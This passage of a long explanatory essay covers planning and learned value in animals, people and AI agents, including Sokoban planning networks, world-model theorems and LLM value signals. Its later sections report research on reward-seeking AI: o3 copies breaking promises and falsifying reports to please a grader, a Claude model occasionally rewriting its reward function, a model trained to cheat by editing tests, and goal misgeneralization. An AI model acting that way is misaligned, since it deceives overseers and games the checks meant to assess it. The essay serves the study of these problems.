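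Dayan and Berridge also have their own explanation for Dickinson's watermelon. They suggest that the idea of a food can become more general with experience, turning into something like "juicy, pleasant food". On this view, the illness became attached to watermelon in particular, so the general idea kept its appeal until he tasted the fruit. One could test this by asking people with a new food aversion to imagine the taste in detail before they go near the food. If Dayan and Berridge are right, imagining it should make them feel sick, whereas Byrnes's original account predicts little reaction until the food is close.

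Dayan and Berridge say that nobody has proposed a full algorithm for such revaluation. They suspect that dopamine contributes to it, because dopamine areas became more active when rats that were short of salt saw the salt lever. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. The response of dopamine cells to salt still varied with the animal's salt balance, so these cells receive information about the need even if the appetite doesn't depend on dopamine in that region.

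### Can animals act for a need they don't have?

The rats had to act on a need they felt at the time. A customer who orders cake for next week while nauseous has a harder task. In terms of the last formula, she has to value the cake using next week's bodily state instead of today's.

According to the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, only humans can act now for a need they don't feel now. Suddendorf and Corballis named the hypothesis in 1997 and illustrated it with the example that a lion with a full belly is no threat to nearby zebras, but a human with a full belly may be. Byrnes's account suggests that this would be difficult for an animal because hardwired circuits monitor only the present state of the body, so the value they assign to food depends on present hunger, however far away the food is. To act against its present appetite, an animal would need a learned valence, which it could probably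 acquire only by going through the situation at least once.

Few of the best-known studies of animal planning test whether an animal can act for a need it does not yet feel. In Mulcahy and Call's experiment, the apes returned with the right tool in fewer than half of the trials on average, though still more often than chance would predict. But they presumably wanted the food both when they chose the tool and when they used it. Kabadayi and Osvath's five ravens picked the useful object more than three-quarters of the time, and usually did so even when they could have had a small treat immediately. Passing up a small treat for a better one takes self-control, but the ravens, too, could have wanted the food all along. Lind's simpler explanation of these results, that training had made the objects attractive, is a separate objection.

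Naqshbandi and Roberts tested the hypothesis more directly in 2006. They let two squirrel monkeys choose between one date and four, knowing that dates make monkeys thirsty, and took away their water. They returned the water after half an hour if a monkey had taken one date, but only after three hours if it had taken four. The monkeys gradually came to prefer the single date, although they were not thirsty when they chose. Rats in a similar test with raisins did not change their choice, nor did the rhesus monkeys that Paxton and Hampton tested in 2009. Since the squirrel monkeys changed over repeated trials, they may have learned, without ever imagining being thirsty, that taking four dates turns out badly.

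The strongest evidence comes from food-storing western scrub-jays. In 2007 Raby, Dickinson and colleagues had jays spend alternate mornings in two compartments, one where they got breakfast and one where they didn't. After three mornings in each, the birds got pine nuts in the evening and could store them in either compartment. They stored about three times as many in the one without breakfast. In a second experiment, the jays got peanuts in one compartment in the morning and dog kibble in the other, and they tended to store each food in the compartment that lacked it.

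The jays were providing for the next morning, but the experiment did not put their present appetite in conflict with their future one. They might also have been following a simple rule, such as "store food where there has been little of it". In 2021, Amodio and colleagues tested Eurasian jays to try to distinguish this rule from planning. The birds spread their food roughly evenly, which neither explanation predicted.

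Correia, Dickinson and Clayton, also in 2007, did test jays whose present and future appetites differed. A jay that has just eaten a lot of one food temporarily prefers another. All the birds ate their fill of one food before storing food. Before recovering their stores, one group ate the same food again, while the other ate the alternative. On the first trial, both groups mostly stored the food they had not just eaten. On later trials, the group that ate the alternative before recovery shifted towards storing the food they had just eaten, which they would prefer when they recovered it.

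The birds therefore acted against their present appetite, but only after they had experienced the change once, as we would expect from Byrnes's account. Because they needed that experience, their behaviour can also be explained without foresight. When a jay finds something it wants in a tray, the discovery may reactivate its memory of storing the food there, and the reward may make it more likely to store food that way again. Similarly, illness in Zimmerman and colleagues' mice reactivated neurons for a flavour they had tasted half an hour earlier. In 2023 Brea, Clayton and Gerstner built a simulated bird with hunger, a memory for where it had stored food, and learning from reward. It could not imagine the future, yet it reproduced the results of 28 experiments on food-storing birds.

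Other critics argue that even if jays anticipate their needs, they may do so only when storing food. So the experiments cast doubt on the claim that animals always follow their present appetite, but they don't establish that any animal represents a future appetite. Learning from past rewards can also lead an animal to act for a need it doesn't feel, so such behavior is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem.

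### People who order ahead

People can represent a future need, since they can say that they will be hungry tomorrow, but their present state still affects what they choose. In 2006 Atance and Meltzoff gave children aged three to five salty pretzels, which made them thirsty, and asked whether they would want pretzels or water the next day. Most chose water. Children who had not eaten pretzels mostly chose pretzels.

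Read and van Leeuwen studied adults in 1998. They asked 200 employees in Amsterdam to choose a snack for delivery a week later. The options included healthy snacks such as apples and unhealthy ones such as chocolate bars. Some people chose right after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry, and the snack was due at one of the same two times. Participants chose an unhealthy snack this often:

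| | Will be hungry at delivery | Will be full at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Hunger at the time of the choice raised the share of unhealthy snacks by 22 percentage points in the first column and 16 in the second, an average of 19. Expected hunger at delivery raised it by 36 and 30 points, an average of 33. People therefore gave more weight to how they expected to feel in a week than to how they felt when choosing, but their present hunger still had a substantial effect. When the snacks arrived, participants could change their minds, and many more took something unhealthy than had planned to.

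Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin call this kind of mistake *projection bias*. In their 2003 model, a person's predicted enjoyment of an outcome $o$ lies between its worth in the future state and its worth in the present one:

$$\text{predicted value} = (1-\alpha)\,u(o, m_{\text{later}}) + \alpha\,u(o, m_{\text{now}})$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, a person predicts perfectly, and when $\alpha$ is 1, the prediction depends only on present needs. We can roughly estimate $\alpha$ from the snack choices if we assume that the share of unhealthy choices rises linearly with predicted value. This gives $19 / (19 + 33)$, or about 0.37.

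In 2007, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang looked for the same bias in more than two million catalogue orders of cold-weather items such as coats and boots. Someone who orders on a very cold day may overestimate how much they will want a warm coat later, and then send it back. When the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower, the chance of a return was 3.95 percent higher. This is a relative increase, so a return rate of 15 percent would rise to about 15.6 percent. The effect on returns is small, partly because most people keep what they order whatever the weather. But when the researchers fitted a model of how buyers decide, they estimated $\alpha$ at between 0.31 and 0.50, which is similar to the rough figure from the snacks.

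These results show that present needs bias what people order for the future but don't fully determine it. If hunger at the time of ordering had been the only influence, the time of delivery would have made no difference to the choice of snack. The results don't distinguish between Byrnes's account and its rivals. A valence predictor that receives both the present feeling of hunger and the thought of next week's hunger could produce this pattern, but so could a planner that starts from how it feels now and doesn't adjust enough.

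We can apply the same formula to the nauseous customer, although nausea may not work like hunger or cold. Suppose the cake is worth 10 to her when she is well and −10 when she is sick. With $\alpha$ at 0.37, she values next week's cake at $0.63 \times 10 - 0.37 \times 10$, or 2.6. If making the phone call is worth −1 to her and she doesn't discount the wait, ordering is worth 1.6. But if she is so sick that the cake is worth −20 to her now, its predicted value falls to −1.1. She would then need another motive to phone, such as wanting to be a sensible person.

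## Whether artificial agents come to plan in this way

Researchers have to infer an animal's plans from its behaviour or from recordings of a small sample of its cells. With an artificial agent, they know the reward rule exactly and can read or change every number inside the agent, so they can check much more directly whether learned values and a learned model produce plans. Engineers can build planning into an agent, or training can produce it in a network that nobody designed to plan.

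### Planning by design

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that combines a learned model, learned values and search. MuZero turns its input, such as a Go board, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Its model takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. From each hidden state, the program also predicts which actions are promising and the state's value. DeepMind didn't give the model the rules of the game. The hidden states only have to make these predictions accurate, so they don't have to reproduce the board.

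To choose a move, MuZero simulates many lines of play. When a line reaches a position that is new to the search, the program uses its learned value for that position instead of playing on to the end, and updates the averages for the moves that led there. Suppose it were choosing between two bakeries. One line through the first bakery reaches "order placed", with a value of 9, and another reaches "shop shut", with a value of 0. The first bakery's average falls to 4.5, and the search turns to the second. Learned values let the search stop early, as Johnson suggested for his rats' sweeps.

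MuZero reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go. Unlike in Atari games, where it gets points along the way, it gets no reward in these board games until the end, so its value estimates have to link even the earliest moves to the final result.

The Dreamer agents learn a model that predicts what follows from their actions, and they use it mainly for practice. They train a policy and a critic on sequences imagined with the model, much as Sutton's Dyna programs did. When they act, they follow the policy without searching. The third version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first program to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch, without learning from human players. It succeeded only occasionally, according to *TransDreamerV3* (2025), perhaps because its memory didn't reach back far enough.

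Getting a diamond in Minecraft takes around 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. The player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to get stone for a better pickaxe, and use that to get iron for one that can mine diamond. In each episode, DreamerV3 got one point the first time it obtained each of twelve items, from a log to the diamond itself. With its discount factor of 0.997, a point 24,000 actions away counts for less than a billionth of a billionth of a point, but a point for a log 100 actions away counts for 0.74. Without the points for earlier items, the agent would have had almost nothing to learn from. These points were also unlikely to draw the agent away from the diamond, because it could get each one only once per episode and the items are steps towards the diamond.

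Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from recordings of human players and never practised in the game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that it then improved by reinforcement learning inside its own model of the game and also obtained diamonds. During the test, a sequence of prompts led it through the intermediate tasks. In both projects, people chose these tasks, whereas Byrnes's customer has to come up with her own.

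### A plan that nobody designed

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto target squares. The player can't pull, so pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network called DRC to play it. The network receives the board and outputs a move and an estimate of the position's value. It is model-free, meaning nothing in its design or training requires it to predict the next position. But its memory is laid out as a grid that matches the board, and it processes this memory several times before each move.

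*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, describes an agent that gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing it off, −0.1 for every step and 10 for solving the level. The first two rewards work like a potential equal to the number of boxes on targets, so the agent can't increase its total reward by pushing a box on and off.

The trained agent often paces in circles before it touches a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Pacing gives the network more time to compute. When researchers gave it extra time by showing it the first position ten times before it could move, its solve rate rose by 4.7 percent.

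An agent with only good reflexes might also benefit from extra time, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside the network. They used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read one fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, yet they did far better than probes that received the board itself. They were also very small, so they are unlikely to have worked out the plans themselves.

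Together, the answers formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced one that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the routes better predicted what it did later.

To test whether the agent acted on these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction to the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows how often this happened when they changed each of the network's three layers, compared with adding random patterns of similar size.

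| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe patterns | Agent's route: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns sometimes worked too, so disturbing the network accounts for part of the effect, but they worked much less often, especially in the third layer. The network's choice of moves depends on a future it represents in advance, and it finds routes through levels it has never seen. This comes close to foresighted planning as defined at the start, on the scale of a small puzzle. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether a general agent would learn to plan in any environment.

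### How the network extends, drops and selects routes

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, traced how a DRC network builds its routes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one number for every square, and 59 of them describe routes. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves ten to fifty steps ahead. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5 percent.

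A route starts as activity next to a box or a target. Learned connections copy this activity to the next square in the same direction, so the route grows square by square from both ends. The connections that produce turns are weaker, so routes tend to go straight until something is in the way. The learned connections encode the fact that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right, so training for reward alone has produced part of a world model.

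When a route hits a wall, the activity there becomes negative. This spreads back along the route and weakens it until an alternative from an earlier turning can take over. In a test, forcing the activity at a wall to be positive made the network plan a route straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change prevented the weakening in 85 percent of cases in the channels for distant moves and 49 percent in the channels for near moves.

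Two routes can also leave the same square in different directions. The channels for the next few moves suppress each other, so only the direction with the stronger activity stays active. When the researchers cut these connections, both routes stayed active.

The activity resembles a value, since it spreads from the target and determines which route the network takes. But it doesn't shrink as a route gets longer, although the reward rule penalizes every step. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route's two ends meet first. When the researchers gave it partly finished routes of 13 and 7 steps, each with two squares left to fill in, it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. So the network selects plans by a different standard from the reward rule that trained it, even though the two usually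 lead to the same choice. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal.

The Sokoban network is good evidence that ordinary reward learning can produce a planner, but weaker evidence for Byrnes's particular mechanism. The network evaluates many routes at once, while Byrnes's customer compares whole thoughts one after another. The network also didn't get its model from a separate process of prediction. And its designers gave it a memory shaped like the board, which makes it easy to pass a plan from one square to the next, whereas a plan to order a cake has no such layout.

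### What an agent must know to reach many goals

The Sokoban network learned some of the consequences of its actions without being told to. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that any agent able to reach enough different goals must have learned some of the consequences of its actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term "world model" has many meanings. Here it means estimates of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

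The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "phone the bakery, then be at home on Monday", or a choice between sequences. The *depth* $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. An observer can then use the agent's choices to calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with an error of at most

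$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1-P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a bakery delivers on time with probability 0.8, and the agent achieves at least 80 percent of the best possible success rate. The error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals with 41 subgoals, and at most about 0.03 if it can handle goals with 401.

The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. For example, a customer who will place ten orders with a bakery might first have to choose one of two aims, "more than seven arrive on time" or "at most seven do". A competent customer picks the likelier one. If she picks "more than seven" but would not pick "more than eight", an observer can infer from her choices alone that the bakery is on time about 80 percent of the time.

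Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals. The researchers prove, however, that the method can recover nothing from an agent that is competent only at goals it must reach with its next action.

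The Sokoban network falls outside the theorem because it has only one goal and can make moves it can't undo. The requirement that the agent see everything may be less important, since *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

The theorem supports the part of Byrnes's account that concerns knowledge. An agent that can reach many distant goals must have information about what leads to what. But *General agents contain world models* (2025), another version of the paper, cautions that this doesn't show whether the agent uses the information to plan. The theorem also implies nothing about values. The observer gives the agent each goal, so two agents that would do opposite things if left alone could give the same answers and yield the same model.

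### Language models that carry out long tasks

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It first learns to predict text, including many descriptions of what people do and what happens afterwards. It can therefore predict that a cake ordered today will arrive next week, without ever having ordered one.

Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for finishing tasks. For mathematics or programming, an automatic check often gives 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. A popular method, GRPO, has the model try each task several times and compares each attempt's score with the average. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as 0.75 better than expected and each failure as 0.25 worse. In the simplest version, everything the model wrote in an attempt gets the same credit, so a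 pointless detour in a successful attempt gets as much as the step that solved the problem. A long eligibility trace makes the same mistake when it credits the cake to Wednesday's sandwich.

This training has nevertheless produced agents that complete long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this ability with a *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent horizon as how long a human expert takes on tasks at which the agent should succeed half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. The Opus 4.6 figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because few of the test tasks were that long. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities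 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Models also do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)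 reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

A programming task that would take a person a week may need hundreds of steps that depend on each other, but an agent can complete them faster, so it may not have to wait a week for its result. The time horizon therefore shows that these agents can organise many steps, but it doesn't measure how well they learn from delayed rewards.

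### Do language models predict their own success?

Byrnes's planner needs a running estimate of how well things are going, and language models carry information of this kind. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear probe to predict a model's average reward on a task from its internal activity. The probe was about as accurate as a separate critic the size of the model, and often more accurate. But it predicts one number for the whole task, so it may reflect only how hard the task is.

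Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, studied individual steps in a model's answers to mathematics problems. They split each answer into paragraphs, let the model finish the answer many times from the end of each paragraph, and counted how often it succeeded. A paragraph that raises the success rate from 0.3 to 0.8 has a TD error of 0.5, ignoring discounting. Fewer than 1 percent of the units in a layer were enough to predict these errors. In their examples, one unit's activity peaked when the model found a key step and dropped when it made a logical mistake. Xu and colleagues call such units "dopamine neurons" and another small group, which predicts the chance of success, "value neurons".

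Xu and colleagues also switched off the top 1 percent of value neurons in one layer at a time. Across four layers of one model, this reduced accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2 percent to an average of 20.3 percent, while switching off random units had almost no effect. In a further test, switching off the value neurons in one of these layers hardly changed the model's recall of facts. They consider this evidence preliminary, partly because some of the selected units also have unusually strong activity, and switching off such units might do damage for other reasons.

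In another test, the model wrote four candidates for each next paragraph, and the researchers kept the one with the highest predicted TD error. Accuracy averaged 72.3 percent across three models, compared with 66.1 percent when the candidate was chosen at random. This suggests that the models contain useful information about their progress that they don't fully use when generating text. In Byrnes's account, this information should already determine which thought stays.

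Over longer tasks, such signals look weaker. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts by the same agent at the same task. It scored predictors by how often they ranked a failure as riskier than a success, where 0.5 is chance. Early in an attempt, predictors, including probes of the model's internal activity, scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Many earlier studies reported 0.85 or more, but they mixed different tasks, so a predictor could score well by recognising the hard ones. *Last Step Matters* (2026) similarly found that a model's uncertainty during research tasks was a poor guide to failure until the model was 80 to 90 percent of the way through. An agent may switch to a better line of search after seeming lost, or go wrong after seeming confident.

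These results don't show that the agents lack value estimates. Near the start of a task, two attempts by the same agent may have almost the same chance of success, so even perfect estimates would barely differ between them. A better test is whether the estimate changes when something goes well or badly. Xu and colleagues measured this, but only on mathematics problems.

Language models also seem to hold less of a plan internally than the Sokoban network does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to predict the upcoming moves of GPT-OSS-20B in a navigation task. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 66 percent of the time, but it predicted all of the next five correctly only 7 percent of the time, which is still far above the chance rate of about 0.1 percent. However, a language model can write its plan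 down and reread it, so it has less need to keep the whole plan in its internal activity.

### How different are they from Byrnes's agents?

Byrnes thinks language models differ fundamentally from the brain-like agents he describes. In his view, they get most of their abilities by imitating people. A language model learns to predict what a person would write next, and that prediction becomes its output. A brain doesn't turn predictions into actions so directly. A child who expects her father to say "good night" doesn't automatically say it herself. She copies him only if she finds something attractive about doing so. Byrnes's agents also choose their thoughts by learned value and keep learning from reward throughout their lives.

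Reinforcement learning weakens the first part of this argument because it rewards a model for getting the right result, whether or not a person would have reached it the same way. Imitation may still supply most of the steps the model can generate, but people also learn most of their methods from others, as Schmied emphasises. A model that combines predictive training, rewards for success and internal signals of progress has a good deal in common with Byrnes's learner.

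The difference in continued learning is larger. One slice of a new cake can change what the customer wants for years, whereas a language model's connections usually stay fixed once training ends. An agent can note that a tool worked well and use it again, but this is closer to knowing that something is good than to coming to like it. Most agents also lack anything like the hardwired circuits that respond to sugar or hunger while the customer plans.

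It is still unclear whether language models choose their steps by predicted value. Switching off the value neurons made the models much worse at reasoning, but that doesn't show what those neurons normally do. The evidence from Sokoban is clearer because researchers changed the network's plan and saw it carry out the new one. In a similar experiment on a language model, researchers could raise the predicted value of a poor next step, change nothing else, and see whether the model takes that step.

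## Predicting what an agent will come to want

In Byrnes's account, an agent chooses using predictions learned from past rewards, and future rewards affect its choices only through those predictions. The bakery customer, for example, uses them to compare the thought of phoning with the thought of a nap. This makes an agent's goals harder to predict than they would be if reinforcement learning trained it to want reward, as people often say. In that case, the designers of an artificial agent could just read the reward rule they wrote.

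An agent's predictions can differ from its rewards, and knowing about the difference, as Byrnes does with cocaine, doesn't remove it. Only an override would, and he can avoid one by never trying the drug.

An agent comes to want reward itself only if its world model contains a concept of reward and that concept earns credit. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 whenever it puts a piece of rubbish in the bin, and it predicts reward by adding the values of two concepts, "the rubbish is in the bin" and "I am getting reward". If it has only the bin concept at first, that concept earns the full 10. When the robot later learns what reward is, no prediction error remains, so the new concept earns nothing. If it has both concepts from the start, each earns 5. If it understood reward long before it could recognise a bin, the reward concept earns all 10. The same reward rule can therefore produce robots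 that want different things, depending only on the order in which they acquired the concepts.

### Does reinforcement learning produce agents that want reward?

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target of a trained agent. Turner was writing mainly about policy-gradient methods, which change a network so that actions followed by reward become more likely. When someone eats pizza with friends, the reward strengthens thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby", and few of those thoughts are about reward. Suppose a person trains an AI to put rubbish away by pressing a button to reward it, and the AI works out what the button does. Knowing this gives the AI no reason to press the button itself, and even gives it a reason not to, because pressing would teach it to press buttons instead of putting rubbish away.

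Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for leaving descendants, but it produced people who want food and friends.

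One of Turner's readers objected that this works only if reward and the task match perfectly, which they rarely do. An AI that learns from human ratings can almost always do slightly better by considering what the rater will like. Suppose the person with the button overlooks one piece of rubbish in ten, and the robot can tell when that will happen. The bin concept then keeps producing errors, while the concept "I am getting reward" is always right. A simple learner that keeps adjusting both values will end up with a value of 10 on reward and 0 on the bin, whatever it started with. This change is slow, and it takes about ten times as long if the person overlooks only one piece in a hundred.

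Byrnes replied that the details of the learning algorithm can favour one concept over another that predicts slightly better. He added that a clever agent may avoid situations where the two concepts make different predictions, as he avoids addictive drugs. An agent in training has less freedom to do this, since its designers choose the tasks.

Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, when he thought an agent would form other goals long before it knew what reward was, as children do. He changed his mind because a language model, more like the robot that understood reward first, has read about reward and about AIs that pursue it before its reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary training won't by itself produce an agent that reliably chooses reward over the task when it can't have both. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge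 a Claude model into rewriting its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

The opposing case also covers agents that don't care about a number in a computer's memory. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers any agent that aims to be selected by training, or aims at something close to that. Such an agent might want a high score on the current task, or it might want its developers to deploy it, even if that means less reward now. These goals are simple and apply to every task, and training reinforces patterns of thought that apply so widely more often. For example, training can credit "fix the bug" on some tasks and "prove the theorem" on others, but it can credit "do what will score well" on all of them.

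The different versions mostly behave alike during training, so developers can't tell from high scores which one they have. Their behavior would differ if developers honestly offered the agent control of its own reward in a sealed container. An agent that wanted only reward would accept, even if it expected the developers to discard it afterwards, while one that wanted to be deployed would decline and look well behaved. Redwood Research says it is "far from certain" that agents of this kind will arise, since a mix of narrower motives could earn just as much reward.

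### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for such a motive directly. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research studied copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They further trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished at all costs. No document described how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

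Then the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, on a task it could finish only with that tool. A model that wanted only to finish tasks would break its promise equally often after either set of documents.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
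| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. The same was true in a second test, where the model could falsify a report.

The researchers also tested matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They set the preferences of four parties against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European laws. This conflict matters because a model told only that the grader likes double quotes may assume that users like them too. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader, while its choices between the other parties changed comparatively little, so it had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

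This is good evidence that a concept of the grader can gain influence during reinforcement learning, as the argument from credit suggests. But it comes from a single training run, and the increase was weaker in some of the coding tests. It also doesn't show that the grader's approval is the model's main goal, or that the model wants approval for its own sake. An agent that wanted something else, and expected a high score to help, would give the same results. Højmark and colleagues also didn't test Turner's prediction in full. To refute it, an agent would also have to interfere with the reward signal, for example by rewriting its reward function, but these tests measured only whether the model followed the grader's preferences.

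A further result supports the idea that credit spreads to a general concept. Redwood Research had trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on programming tasks where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. When Højmark and colleagues gave this model their documents about coding style, which did not cover editing tests, its choices shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In the same comparison with another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift was only 15 points for the trained version and 2 for the original, so similar training can produce this motive in very different strengths.

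### Goals that fit the training equally well

Much simpler agents, with no concept of a grader, can also learn a goal their designers didn't intend. The best-known case is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The paper uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

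The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The reward rule was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward in training, so the reward did not favor one goal over the other.

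An agent that runs to the right will bump into many coins on the way, so its score can be misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

The agent's network had learned two different substitutes for the coin. Its actor, which picks the moves, had learned to move in one direction, while its critic had learned to value a place. Only the actor controls behaviour in this kind of agent, so the critic's mistake did little harm by itself. An agent like Byrnes's compares plans by their predicted value, so the same mistake would directly affect its behaviour.

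More varied training can help an agent learn the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to teach an agent to find coins anywhere. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze with cheese near the top right corner, a mouse kept using the corner as its guide until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

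*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions may teach an agent little. Suppose "go right" fails in one of every thousand levels and works perfectly in the rest. An agent that always goes right gets 99.9 percent of the best possible average reward, so training has little left to correct. The paper tests training methods that focus on the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the reward it could have earned. Agents trained this way pursued the wrong goal less often than agents trained for average reward, though some still did.

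### When a means becomes an end

An agent can also come to want something that was at first only a step towards its reward. When Byrnes got his first smartphone, he would take it out of his pocket to check Twitter, and the thought of doing so was attractive because of Twitter. After a while, credit assignment had made taking out the phone attractive in itself, and he found himself doing it with no idea why. He concludes that the brain doesn't fundamentally distinguish between wanting something as a means and wanting it for itself, because a thought with high valence persists in both cases.

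Adams's overtrained rats look similar, since they kept pressing for pellets they no longer wanted. But these behaviours may be habits rather than goals. Leaving Byrnes's phone in another room could test this. If reaching for it is only a habit, he should stop when he finds his pocket empty. If he has come to want the phone in his hand, he should get up and look for it, taking a route he has never practised for that purpose.

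Langosco and colleagues observed something closer to a goal in an agent they trained in mazes with keys and locked chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while collecting a key earned nothing by itself. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it needed only half of them and collecting the rest delayed its reward. It could find its way to keys in mazes it had never seen, which it could not have done by repeating a fixed sequence of movements.

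TD learning would eventually correct this mistake if the agent kept learning in mazes full of spare keys. A key has value because it tends to lead to a chest, so useless keys would produce negative errors and their value would fall. The agent didn't improve because its training was over. Language models also usually stop learning when training ends, so a model could keep valuing a means long after it has stopped being useful.

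### When the reward itself pays for the means

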